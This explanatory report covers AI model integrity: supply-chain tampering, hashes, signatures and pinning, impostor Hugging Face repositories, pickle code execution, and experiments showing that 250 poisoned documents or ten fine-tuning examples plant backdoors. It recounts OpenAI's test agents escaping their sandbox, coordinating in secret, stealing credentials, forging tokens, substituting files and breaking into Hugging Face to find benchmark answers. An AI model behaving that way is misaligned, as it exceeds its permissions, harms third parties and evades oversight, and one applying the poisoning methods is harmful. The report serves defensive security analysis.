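# Integrity guarantees for widely deployed AI models: tampering, provenance and verification

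## What model integrity means and why so many now depend on it

An AI model has integrity if the model, its training data and the system running it contain no secret or unauthorised changes. The idea comes from information security, where it has long applied to files and programs. It has become a practical question for AI because most organisations that use a model did not make it. A bank or a ministry gets its model from a developer, often through other companies or volunteers, and cannot tell by looking at it whether somebody altered it on the way.

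### From training data to an answer

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. When a user types a question, software converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The program that does this is short and much the same for all models of one design. A particular model's knowledge, style and refusals all come from its weights.

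Training sets these values automatically, starting from random ones. A program feeds the model a passage of text, compares its guess at the next word with the word that follows, and shifts the weights by tiny amounts in the direction that would have improved the guess. Pre-training repeats this over trillions of words from the web, books and code. In post-training, the developer continues with a much smaller collection of sample answers and human ratings, so that the model follows instructions and declines dangerous ones. The resulting files can be large. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed five years of download records from Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. The average model that people downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion weights, or about 42 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, though the median had 406 million.

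Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell answers over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Either way, several parties handle the model or the materials used to build it before a user reads an answer.

| Step | Who does the work | What somebody could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The developer, data suppliers, anyone who writes on the public web | Plant text that teaches the model a hidden behaviour (data poisoning) |
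| Training | The developer, often on rented computers | Change the data or the training code, skip steps, swap the finished weights |
| Publishing | The developer and a model hub | Replace the file, or offer an impostor under a similar name |
| Converting and adapting | Volunteers, companies, the organisation that will use the model | Slip in extra training or edits along with the announced change |
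| Hosting | A cloud company or the user's own IT department | Run a cheaper model, or change the hidden instructions that precede each question |

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), an Intel Labs proposal for recording a model's whole history, assumes that almost any of these parties may cheat. A company that rents out computing power could poison a customer's data while cleaning it, or cut the training short to save money. A hub could attach one model's signature to another model. Developers could misstate what went into their own models. An outsider can also break into the hub itself, as AI agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

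Users have some influence too, because their conversations often become training data for later versions. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for American policymakers, describes how attackers could coax bad answers out of a chatbot and rate them with a "thumbs up", making the next version more likely to give similar ones.

Conversion is the least familiar step, and for open-weight models it is very common. The usual form is quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision. Sixteen bits can store a weight of 0.4137 almost exactly, but 4 bits allow only sixteen different values, so the weight becomes, say, 0.4. This shrinks a model of 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to about 4, small enough to fit on a laptop, though its answers change slightly. Other people train a published model further on their own examples (fine-tuning), attach a small file of extra weights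 (an adapter), or merge two models into one. Each of these operations produces a derived model, which is a new file with a new maker.

### Sabotage and subversion

Information security has three classic aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. As Banerjee and Aarne apply them to AI systems, confidentiality means that weights, training data and conversations stay secret, and availability means that the service runs when people need it. A thief who copies the weights breaches confidentiality, while a flood of traffic that takes the data centre offline breaches availability. Integrity can fail even when nobody has stolen anything and the service is up, if the model behaves in a way that its legitimate makers never approved or never disclosed. Integrity matters just as much for an open-weight model, even though keeping the weights confidential is no longer an aim.

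The definition needs both "secret" and "unauthorised". An intruder's change is unauthorised. A chief executive who orders engineers to tilt a model in his favour has the authority to do so, but Banerjee and Aarne still count this as an attack on integrity because he conceals it. They consider executives a particularly difficult kind of insider, since senior people can override security controls and pass off unusual access as business. A model that is simply inaccurate can still have perfect integrity.

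Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by their purpose. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve someone else. The crudest subversion is a general political slant, which evaluators can find by asking many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Their example is a coding assistant that writes subtly insecure code when it detects that it is working on a US government project. The most advanced form they describe is a secret loyalty, in which the model consistently tries to advance one person's or group's interests, adapting to circumstances without needing a trigger. They judge that current models are not capable enough for a sophisticated version of this. They also say that the training methods for a secret loyalty and a backdoor may be identical,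 and that the difference is how capable the model is.

They also hold that sabotage is relatively easy to catch because performance tests reveal it, but that is true only of damage that shows all the time. One of their own backdoor examples is a military drone that works normally until it detects a certain visual marker and then malfunctions. This is sabotage carried out through a backdoor, and no ordinary performance test would reveal it. The difference that matters for detecting tampering is whether the change shows all the time or only when triggered.

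### Hashes and signatures

A hash function is a public recipe that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The two words differ by a single bit in the usual computer encoding, yet their hashes have no visible resemblance. Flipping one bit in a 42-gigabyte file of weights changes its hash just as much. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash.

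A hash is useful only if it comes from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who replaces a file on a download page can also replace the hash beside it. Digital signatures address this problem. The developer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Large models come as several files, so the developer lists every file and its hash in a manifest, then uses the private key to compute a signature for the manifest. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest. An attacker can still change a weight and recompute every hash, but can't produce a signature that passes the check without the private key.

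The signature check proves only that a file is the one a certain key holder signed. If an attacker poisoned the training data without the developer's knowledge, the developer will sign the poisoned weights, and the signature will be valid. The developer's signature also doesn't cover converted copies of the model. A quantized copy has different bytes and therefore a different hash, so whoever made it has to sign it again, and the user has to trust that person as well.

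### Why tampering hides better in weights than in code

A program consists of instructions that a reviewer can read. If a new version contains a line that sends passwords to an unknown address, a comparison tool will display that line. The same kind of comparison on a model before and after a legitimate fine-tune may show that billions of weights changed slightly. No single weight encodes a behaviour such as writing insecure code for a particular customer, because each behaviour is spread over many weights that also contribute to other behaviours. If the training data was poisoned, there is no unauthorised edit to the weights to look for, because the normal training process produced the hidden behaviour along with everything else the model learned.

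Testers who can only examine a model from outside cannot try every possible trigger. If the trigger is a string of twelve random lower-case letters, there are about 95 million billion possibilities, and trying a million every second would take some 3,000 years. A real attacker might also require two conditions together, such as an American code base and the name of a particular agency, so that nothing in the developer's test environment sets the behaviour off.

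Banerjee and Aarne are more hopeful about methods that examine a model's internal workings, which can often detect backdoors that outside testing misses. These methods need access to the weights and require a great deal of computation on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and attackers can design backdoors to evade them. Searching the training data instead is hard because a few malicious documents among a great many can be enough to plant a backdoor. Anthropic researchers needed only 250.

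### How many rely on how few

Government employees and software developers already use AI models routinely. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees reported using AI daily or several times a week. They also repeat statements from Microsoft and Google that AI writes 25 to 30 per cent of their new code, though these are too old to be a good guide to current use. More recently, they note, Boris Cherny, who created the programming tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his own code contributions in December 2025. He is not a typical programmer, but AI is clearly writing a growing share of code. A model that writes code can pass a fault on to software that itself contains no AI.

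The figures for model hubs are larger and better documented. In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and verified accounts for more than 30 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, though having an account does not mean that a company uses a model daily. The number of hosted models grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese-language article by 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) on Hugging Face's summer report.

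Very few of those models are widely used. The summer report found that 85.6 per cent of them had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5 per cent accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most popular models of each week over 265 weeks, which gave 2,875 different models with 49.6 per cent of downloads between them. That was roughly 0.15 per cent of the models on the hub at the time. Hugging Face's spring survey and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* appear to have misread this result, since both attribute about half of all downloads to just 200 models, a fourteenth of the actual number.

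Download counts show which models people and machines fetch most, but they are weak evidence of how many people depend on them. Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads in six months for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion for 851,000 models over five years, because they allowed each user one download per day and removed rarely used models. Raw counts record requests for files. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* points out that one person or one automated test can generate many requests, and that none proves anybody used the model. Longpre and colleagues mention a popular piece of AI software whose automatic tests repeatedly fetch the same small, outdated Meta model.

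Descent is a better measure of dependence. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, using uploaders' labels for which model theirs came from. One modest tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen derive directly from Granite, of which thirteen are quantized copies and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have descendants of their own, so most of the family derives from Granite through one of those two, and an alteration to either could be passed on to every model derived from it.

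Other families are far larger. Constellation Research, quoting the summer report, gives 151,448 derived models for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, with Qwen gaining roughly 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. In March Hugging Face counted 113,000 models built on Qwen, but over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. Commercial products are also built on such models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese one. According to the summer report, most American open models above 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese models.

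Much of this traffic passes through groups that don't train base models. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. Among models less than a year old, lmstudio-community had 16.4 per cent of downloads, compared with 9.6 per cent for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Many users of a well-known model therefore run a file produced by someone other than its developer.

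Documentation is also declining. Models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 and about 39 per cent in 2025. Laufer and colleagues found that the model card, the page that describes a model, is on average about twice as long for a parent model as for a model derived from it, and that some 30 per cent of derived models have a card labelled as automatically generated.

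These hub figures leave out models that companies sell only as a service, where the customer receives no file to hash. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that such closed models account for 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue.

### Is this an infrastructure problem?

Those who call model integrity an infrastructure problem see it much like the safety of a water supply. Many households draw on a few sources, so one contamination reaches all of them, and each household is badly placed to test the water. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an invented case set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a leading coding assistant, which then inserts small vulnerabilities into American software. When the developer finds out nine months later, nobody can tell the sound code from the bad, and companies rewrite years of work. The scenario illustrates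 why the damage would exceed the loss of one product, though it is not evidence of how likely such an attack is.

The argument also assumes that derived models inherit faults from their base model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, observes that a developer's decisions become the defaults for everyone downstream, and that users without the training data and code may be unable to audit the model fully. Derived models may not always inherit a hidden behaviour, however. A quantized copy keeps nearly all of the original's behaviour, so it very probably keeps a backdoor too, but Banerjee and Aarne themselves note that post-training can remove what an attacker planted in pre-training. A family of 150,000 derived models is therefore an upper limit on how many could inherit a fault from the base, and the actual number would depend on the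 fault and on what each maker did afterwards.

Sellers have less incentive to protect a model's integrity than its availability, because an outage costs them money the same day, while a subverted model keeps bringing in revenue. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that a backdoor would damage a developer's reputation if it came to light, but many of the controls they recommend slow down the developer's own staff, and customers cannot see whether those controls are in place. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that the market alone will not pay for enough protection, and they want the US government to fund tests, standards and research.

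A sceptic can answer that the software industry has long dealt with the same problem. Millions of programs share a few libraries, attackers have slipped malicious code into some of them, and the industry responded with access controls, signed releases, tamper-proof logs and checks on insiders. Banerjee and Aarne's advice on protecting weights consists largely of such measures, and *Atlas* builds on existing tools for tracking software. Banerjee and Aarne also argue that financially motivated criminals have easier ways to make money, and that sabotage by states is unlikely at current levels of capability. Some direct edits to weights are easy to detect. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise causes a jump in the model's error rate that any comparison with saved copies would reveal. A buyer who still has doubts can treat the model as untrusted, limit what it may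 do, and check its work with a model from another developer.

The sceptic is right about the later part of the chain. Once a developer has fixed the weights of a release, protecting them from substitution is a file-security problem that hashes, signatures and access controls handle well. The evidence about traces is weaker than it looks, because zeroing and noise are crude edits that damage the model, and an attacker who wants people to keep using it would avoid both. Ordinary software security helps least before the release, when faults enter as data and leave no line of code to review. A software customer can sometimes rebuild a program from its source and compare the result. Banerjee and Aarne point out that training can't normally be repeated in this way, because two runs on the same data give different weights, so an auditor who gets a different result has learned little.

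Using a second supplier as a check is sound advice, but it is less effective when many products derive from a few base models. Two companies' products provide independent checks only if they derive from different base models. Buyers often have to rely on the sellers for that information, because the lineage records on the hub depend on what uploaders choose to declare.

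## The Hugging Face hub in 2026: an intrusion and impostor repositories

Hugging Face, a company and model hub, hosts most of those lineage records and most of the open-weight files they describe. Two incidents in 2026 tested how far its users can rely on what they download. In May, somebody uploaded a malicious repository that looked like one of OpenAI's, which required no break-in. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers.

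### How the hub stores and identifies files

Every model on the hub has a repository, a folder that holds the weight files, configuration, the model card and sometimes program code. Its address combines an account name with a model name, as in openai/privacy-filter. Datasets have repositories too, and so do Spaces, the small applications that users run on the hub. Hugging Face manages all these repositories with Git, a version-control system. When an owner changes something, Git stores a commit, which is a snapshot of the whole folder with a date, an author and a link to the previous commit. Each commit has a 40-character hash that depends on every file and on the previous commit's hash, so nobody can alter an old file without changing the hashes of all later commits.

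Git doesn't handle files as big as model weights well, so the repository contains a short text file in place of each weight file. The text file gives the weight file's size and SHA-256 hash, and the hub keeps the weights in separate storage. If an intruder swapped the weights in storage but left the text file alone, the weights would no longer match the recorded hash. If the intruder also updated the text file to match, the commit hash would change.

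These hashes let a user pin a version. Download programs normally fetch the owner's latest upload, but a user who requests a particular commit hash will get the same files even if the owner later changes the repository. A label such as "v1.0" gives less protection because the owner can move it to another commit. Pinning a commit hash still leaves some risks. The standard download program checks a file's size but not its hash, which users have to check separately. Some models also load code from a second repository, which needs its own pin. Commit hashes rely on SHA-1, an older function for which researchers can construct two files with the same hash. However, Git detects the known technique, and the weight files have their own SHA-256 hashes.

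Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for known malware, passwords and access keys left in by mistake, and suspicious instructions in file formats that can contain code. Several security companies contribute scanners. One of them, Protect AI, reported in April 2025 that it had examined 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious items in 51,700 models, though a suspicious item is often harmless. The hub shows a warning beside a flagged file and usually leaves it available. None of these scanners tests how a model behaves, so they don't detect hidden behaviour edited into the weights.

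### The July intrusion

ExploitGym tests whether an AI system can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In July 2026 OpenAI was using it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI ran both as agents, meaning that a program let them issue commands on a computer and react to the results, and it turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents got from the sealed test environment to the internet by exploiting flaws in an internal service for software packages. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks and tried to get them.

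Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* summarises an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the activity against Hugging Face.

Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, and Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, dated from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. The animated replay in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* gives the exact total as 17,613. Many of these actions took place on other people's computers. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected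 its description of the duration. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, from Saturday July 11 to Monday July 13.

The agents entered through the service that processes uploaded datasets for preview. They uploaded datasets designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose their own files, including access credentials, and later run the agents' commands. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of these servers, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the Italian IT company noze, attributes the worst of the intrusion to an ordinary mistake. Somebody had given a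 shared account administrator rights over several clusters (groups of servers managed together), and the agents stole that account's credential. The agents also found the key that Hugging Face's systems use to sign access tokens, which let them forge tokens that the systems accepted. One agent used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one object that contained 136 keys. According to noze, several monitoring tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody put them together in time. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and learned of its own role on July 20, when it connected the two events.

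The agents could change files as well as steal them. The Hacker News, in *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), reports that they gained write access to some of Hugging Face's internal source code on GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code. OpenAI says that on July 13 agents changed one private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main code. This triggered the automatic build and test system, which ran the agents' command to contact an outside server. Someone then closed the pull request and deleted the branch, the side copy that held the change, and nothing from it reached a release.

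According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. That summary is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. A pull request needs a branch with at least one commit, so both must have existed for a while. Dubach describes a narrower finding, that no unauthorised change shipped, which fits OpenAI's account.

Agents also had a way into public repositories without breaking into Hugging Face. On July 10, one of them found 14 users' access credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub, and posted the credentials for the other agents. Anyone with such a credential can upload a new version of its owner's model, and the hub will record the upload as an ordinary commit by the owner.

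| What was at stake | Access the agents gained | What Hugging Face reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal source code | Write access to some repositories, one changed on an unmerged branch | No unauthorised change that shipped |
| Container images (packaged programs) and published software packages | A command of theirs ran in the build and test system | Files match their expected hashes |
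| Internal database of the dataset service | Read access | No writes from the machines examined, no bulk extraction |
| Customer datasets | Five read, apparently linked to the benchmark | No others affected |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | Credentials of 14 users with write access | No evidence of tampering |

### How much the checks established

In its July 16 notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that its container images and published packages were "verified clean". The second claim is stronger. Images and packages have expected hashes, and noze reports that the published ones matched theirs, which is positive evidence provided that the agents could not reach the list of expected hashes. Hugging Face described no such comparison for the public models. By July 27 it was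 stating more firmly that, apart from the five datasets, the intrusion had affected no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. But the summary of the timeline includes no further check on models that would justify the change.

There are still decent reasons to believe the claim. The agents were looking for benchmark answers, and altering a stranger's language model would not have supplied any. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, as saying that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the action. Most of the 17,600 actions failed.

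Motive is weak protection, however, because the same group of agents substituted files where that helped them. On OpenAI's network, one of them tampered with the package service so that a request for a trusted test image could return a copy the agents controlled. OpenAI found no sign that any other job ran the substituted copy. Shivam reports that METR also found that agents tried to replace ExploitGym's targets with modified versions.

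The logs can't settle the matter either. Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions partly from records on an outside computer they had used as a base, and the 17,600 actions it recovered may not be all they performed. The agents also scrambled their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic. Forged tokens make this work harder because a request with a valid token looks like one from Hugging Face's own software. Agents wrote to public repositories too, using datasets on the hub to pass commands and store stolen material. Hugging Face presumably counts these as the attacker's own datasets, though OpenAI mentions one that an agent "repurposed" without identifying its owner.

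To show that the public models had not been tampered with, Hugging Face would need a list of every file's hash from before the intrusion, stored where the agents could not have edited it. It would then have to recompute the hashes from the files the hub serves today, without relying on the values recorded in the repositories, and trace every difference to a commit that the owner confirms. Developers who kept their own copies could check their own models this way, as could users who had pinned a version and saved the files.

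The list would have to be older than July. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as May 13. Researchers who reviewed the activity stressed that they had no evidence of a breach at that time. OpenAI reports that on May 26 agents used six exposed user tokens to create a repository on the hub.

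A comparison on this scale is feasible. Since 1.5 per cent of the nearly 3 million models account for almost all downloads, checking about 44,000 models would cover most of what people use. Even at 42 gigabytes each, they would total less than 2 million gigabytes. One processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would take about three weeks, and a thousand cores would take about half an hour if the storage could deliver the data fast enough.

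Ideally, an outside party would do the comparison. Hugging Face said it worked with forensic specialists, but noze noted that the timeline was still the victim's own report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later assessed how OpenAI's agents had behaved, not whether the hub's files match the originals. Probably nobody altered a public model in July, but the published evidence does not prove it.

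Hugging Face has since closed the paths by which uploaded datasets could run code, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced its credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This advice matters as much for integrity as the repairs, because anyone with a leaked user token can access that user's models without breaking into the hub.

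### Impostors and abandoned names

OpenAI published a model called Privacy Filter at openai/privacy-filter in April 2026. In early May an impostor repository appeared at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Its makers had copied OpenAI's model card word for word and added a script, loader.py, which installed software that steals data from the user's computer. About 18 hours later the repository was first on the hub's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, identified the malicious script on May 7. Hugging Face then disabled the repository and several related repositories under another account.

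That many downloads in 18 hours is nearly four per second. The attackers may have generated many of them to push the repository up the list, so the total can't be used to estimate how many computers ran the script. The ranking still helped deceive visitors, who saw a familiar model name, a professional description and apparent popularity, all of which the attackers could copy or fake. The account name was the only part of the address they could not copy.

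Hashes did not expose the fake repository because its files matched their recorded hashes, and a user who pinned the version would have kept receiving the malicious one. Hugging Face gives confirmed organisations a badge, but a program that fetches a model by its address does not check for it. A signature made with OpenAI's key would have distinguished the real model from the fake, if OpenAI had provided one and users had checked it.

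In 2025 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks described what they called model namespace reuse. When an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, a stranger can register the name and upload a different model under the old address. Any program that still contains the address then fetches the stranger's files. Models that have moved to a new owner are also vulnerable. The hub normally forwards requests from the old address to the new one, but stops once somebody takes over the old name and recreates the repository.

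The researchers tried this on the model catalogues of Google and Microsoft, which let customers run Hugging Face models on rented machines. Both catalogues still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered abandoned account names, uploaded models containing their own code, launched the models through the catalogues, and gained access to the machines running them. Google responded by scanning its catalogue daily for models without an author.

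Pinning works against this trick. The stranger's repository does not contain the commit specified in the program, so the download fails. A company can also avoid the problem by keeping its own copy of every model it depends on. Neither measure protects someone who picked an impostor in the first place.

### Files that run code when a program loads them

The fake Privacy Filter did its damage with a script, but for years a file of weights could do the same. Most AI research uses the programming language Python, where models were usually saved in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, which the program opening the file carries out as it reads them. An instruction can call almost any function available on the computer, so a malicious file of weights can download something or copy passwords, and then deliver a model that works normally.

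Hugging Face introduced an alternative called safetensors in 2022. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, number format, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is raw numbers, so it contains nothing for a program to execute. Trail of Bits, a security company, reviewed the format in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

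Older files remain in circulation, and software makers have tried to make them safer to load. PyTorch, the library most developers use to build models, has accepted only a restricted set of pickle instructions by default since January 2025. Three months later, its maintainers disclosed that a malicious file could bypass the same restriction in earlier versions.

Scanning is less reliable. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on the hub that had got past Hugging Face's pickle scanner, and named the technique nullifAI. The makers had packed their files in an unusual archive format and placed the harmful instructions ahead of a fault in the data. The scanner could not analyse the damaged file properly, but Python carried out the instructions before it reached the fault. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of the report, and the scanner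 now handles such files. A more basic weakness is that the scanner worked from a list of dangerous functions, while Python offers many ways to achieve the same effect with functions not on the list.

Safetensors also protects only the weight file. A repository may include Python code for an unusual model design, which the loading program runs if the user allows it. Files for running a model on a personal computer often contain a chat template, a short piece of text and logic that formats each conversation before the model receives it. Someone who repackages a model can add an instruction to the template without changing any weights. The file's hash will change, but users expect that of a repackaged model.

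The agents broke into Hugging Face's own servers through the same confusion between data and programs. The datasets they used looked like collections of examples with some configuration attached, but the servers acted on the configuration as instructions. A hub faces this risk before its users do because it opens strangers' files to preview and scan them.

### Nvidia's purchase

In September 2026 The Next Web reported that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the hub open. The Straits Times later described Hugging Face as "recently acquired". A month after the announcement, there is no apparent effect on the hub's rankings, scanning or access rules.

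Nvidia publishes models on the hub, including its own conversions of other developers' models. Hugging Face used one of these conversions in the July investigation because the safety filters of the commercial models it tried first had blocked much of the work. According to noze, the investigators decoded the agents' traffic with Nvidia's quantized copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The copy uses a number format that Nvidia designed for its own chips. As owner of the hub, Nvidia could favour such formats, or its own models, in search results and default settings, and makers of competing chips would have reason to object. No evidence has emerged that it has done so.

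The purchase could strengthen or weaken security. Nvidia is far richer than Hugging Face and can pay for the monitoring and separation of systems that the hub lacked in July. But the purchase would also put chips, models and the main distribution site under one company, so a single intruder or executive might reach more of the supply chain. Nvidia's promise of openness covers who may upload and download, but gives outsiders no way to confirm that the hub serves the files developers uploaded. Users who get a model's hash or signature directly from its developer can check their download no matter who owns the hub, but those who rely on the hub's own pages now have to trust Nvidia as well.

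## The 250-document experiment: hidden behaviour planted through training data

A matching hash or signature does not protect users if the model already had a backdoor when its developer signed it. An attacker can plant one without breaking into the developer's systems, by publishing text on the web that the developer later collects as training data. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption and found that it fails for a simple backdoor. The researchers worked mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

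### Seventy-two poisoned models

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

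The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pre-training, while many other backdoors appear only after a model has learned to follow instructions.

To measure whether the attack worked, the researchers gave each model 300 unfinished texts, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of its continuations. A perplexity of 50 means the average token is as hard to predict as one drawn from 50 equally likely tokens. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded and the attack had worked.

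The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. It worked even on the 13-billion-parameter models, which had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest ones.

Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. The researchers took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, resumed its training from the halfway point, and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1 and 5 per cent, but success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Extra clean data also did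 not protect GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service.

### Why the count matters more than the share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016 per cent, or one token in about 620,000. The table compares this with an attack that needs 0.1 per cent of the data, the share used in an earlier experiment that Souly and colleagues cite.

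| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1 per cent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

An attacker who had to supply 0.1 per cent of the training data for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need some 6 million documents, which would take a large organisation to produce, but one person can write 250. If 250 documents are still enough at that scale, the attacker's work stays the same as datasets grow, while the documents could enter through more websites. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used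 training dataset. That 0.27 per cent is over a thousand times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-weight model.

Nobody has fully explained why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the training data. Clean documents may also do little to undo the planted behaviour, because they don't contain the trigger.

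A small fixed number of documents is also hard to find by inspection. If documents in the largest dataset average 1,000 tokens, the dataset contains 260 million documents, and an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250. Banerjee and Aarne report a case from outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the model then let users get round its safety rules. Their source for the attack and its success is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

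### What the experiment leaves open

Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives post-training. The behaviours they tested, gibberish and a change of language, are also simple. A more complicated behaviour, such as taking harmful actions in a particular setting, may need more examples. Anthropic, quoted in Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, was unsure whether the trend continues in larger models or applies to backdoors in code.

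The last doubt is important because 13 billion weights is small by current standards. The experiment puts the threshold for this behaviour somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, but another behaviour could have a very different threshold. The experiment still refutes the idea that a large volume of clean data is enough to protect a model.

### Ten examples and an hour of fine-tuning

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, needed far fewer examples in 2026. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to change its JavaScript coding conventions, and it kept to the new style even when told not to. She then tried to make it write insecure code, and after ten poisoned examples it reliably produced code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer.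 The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

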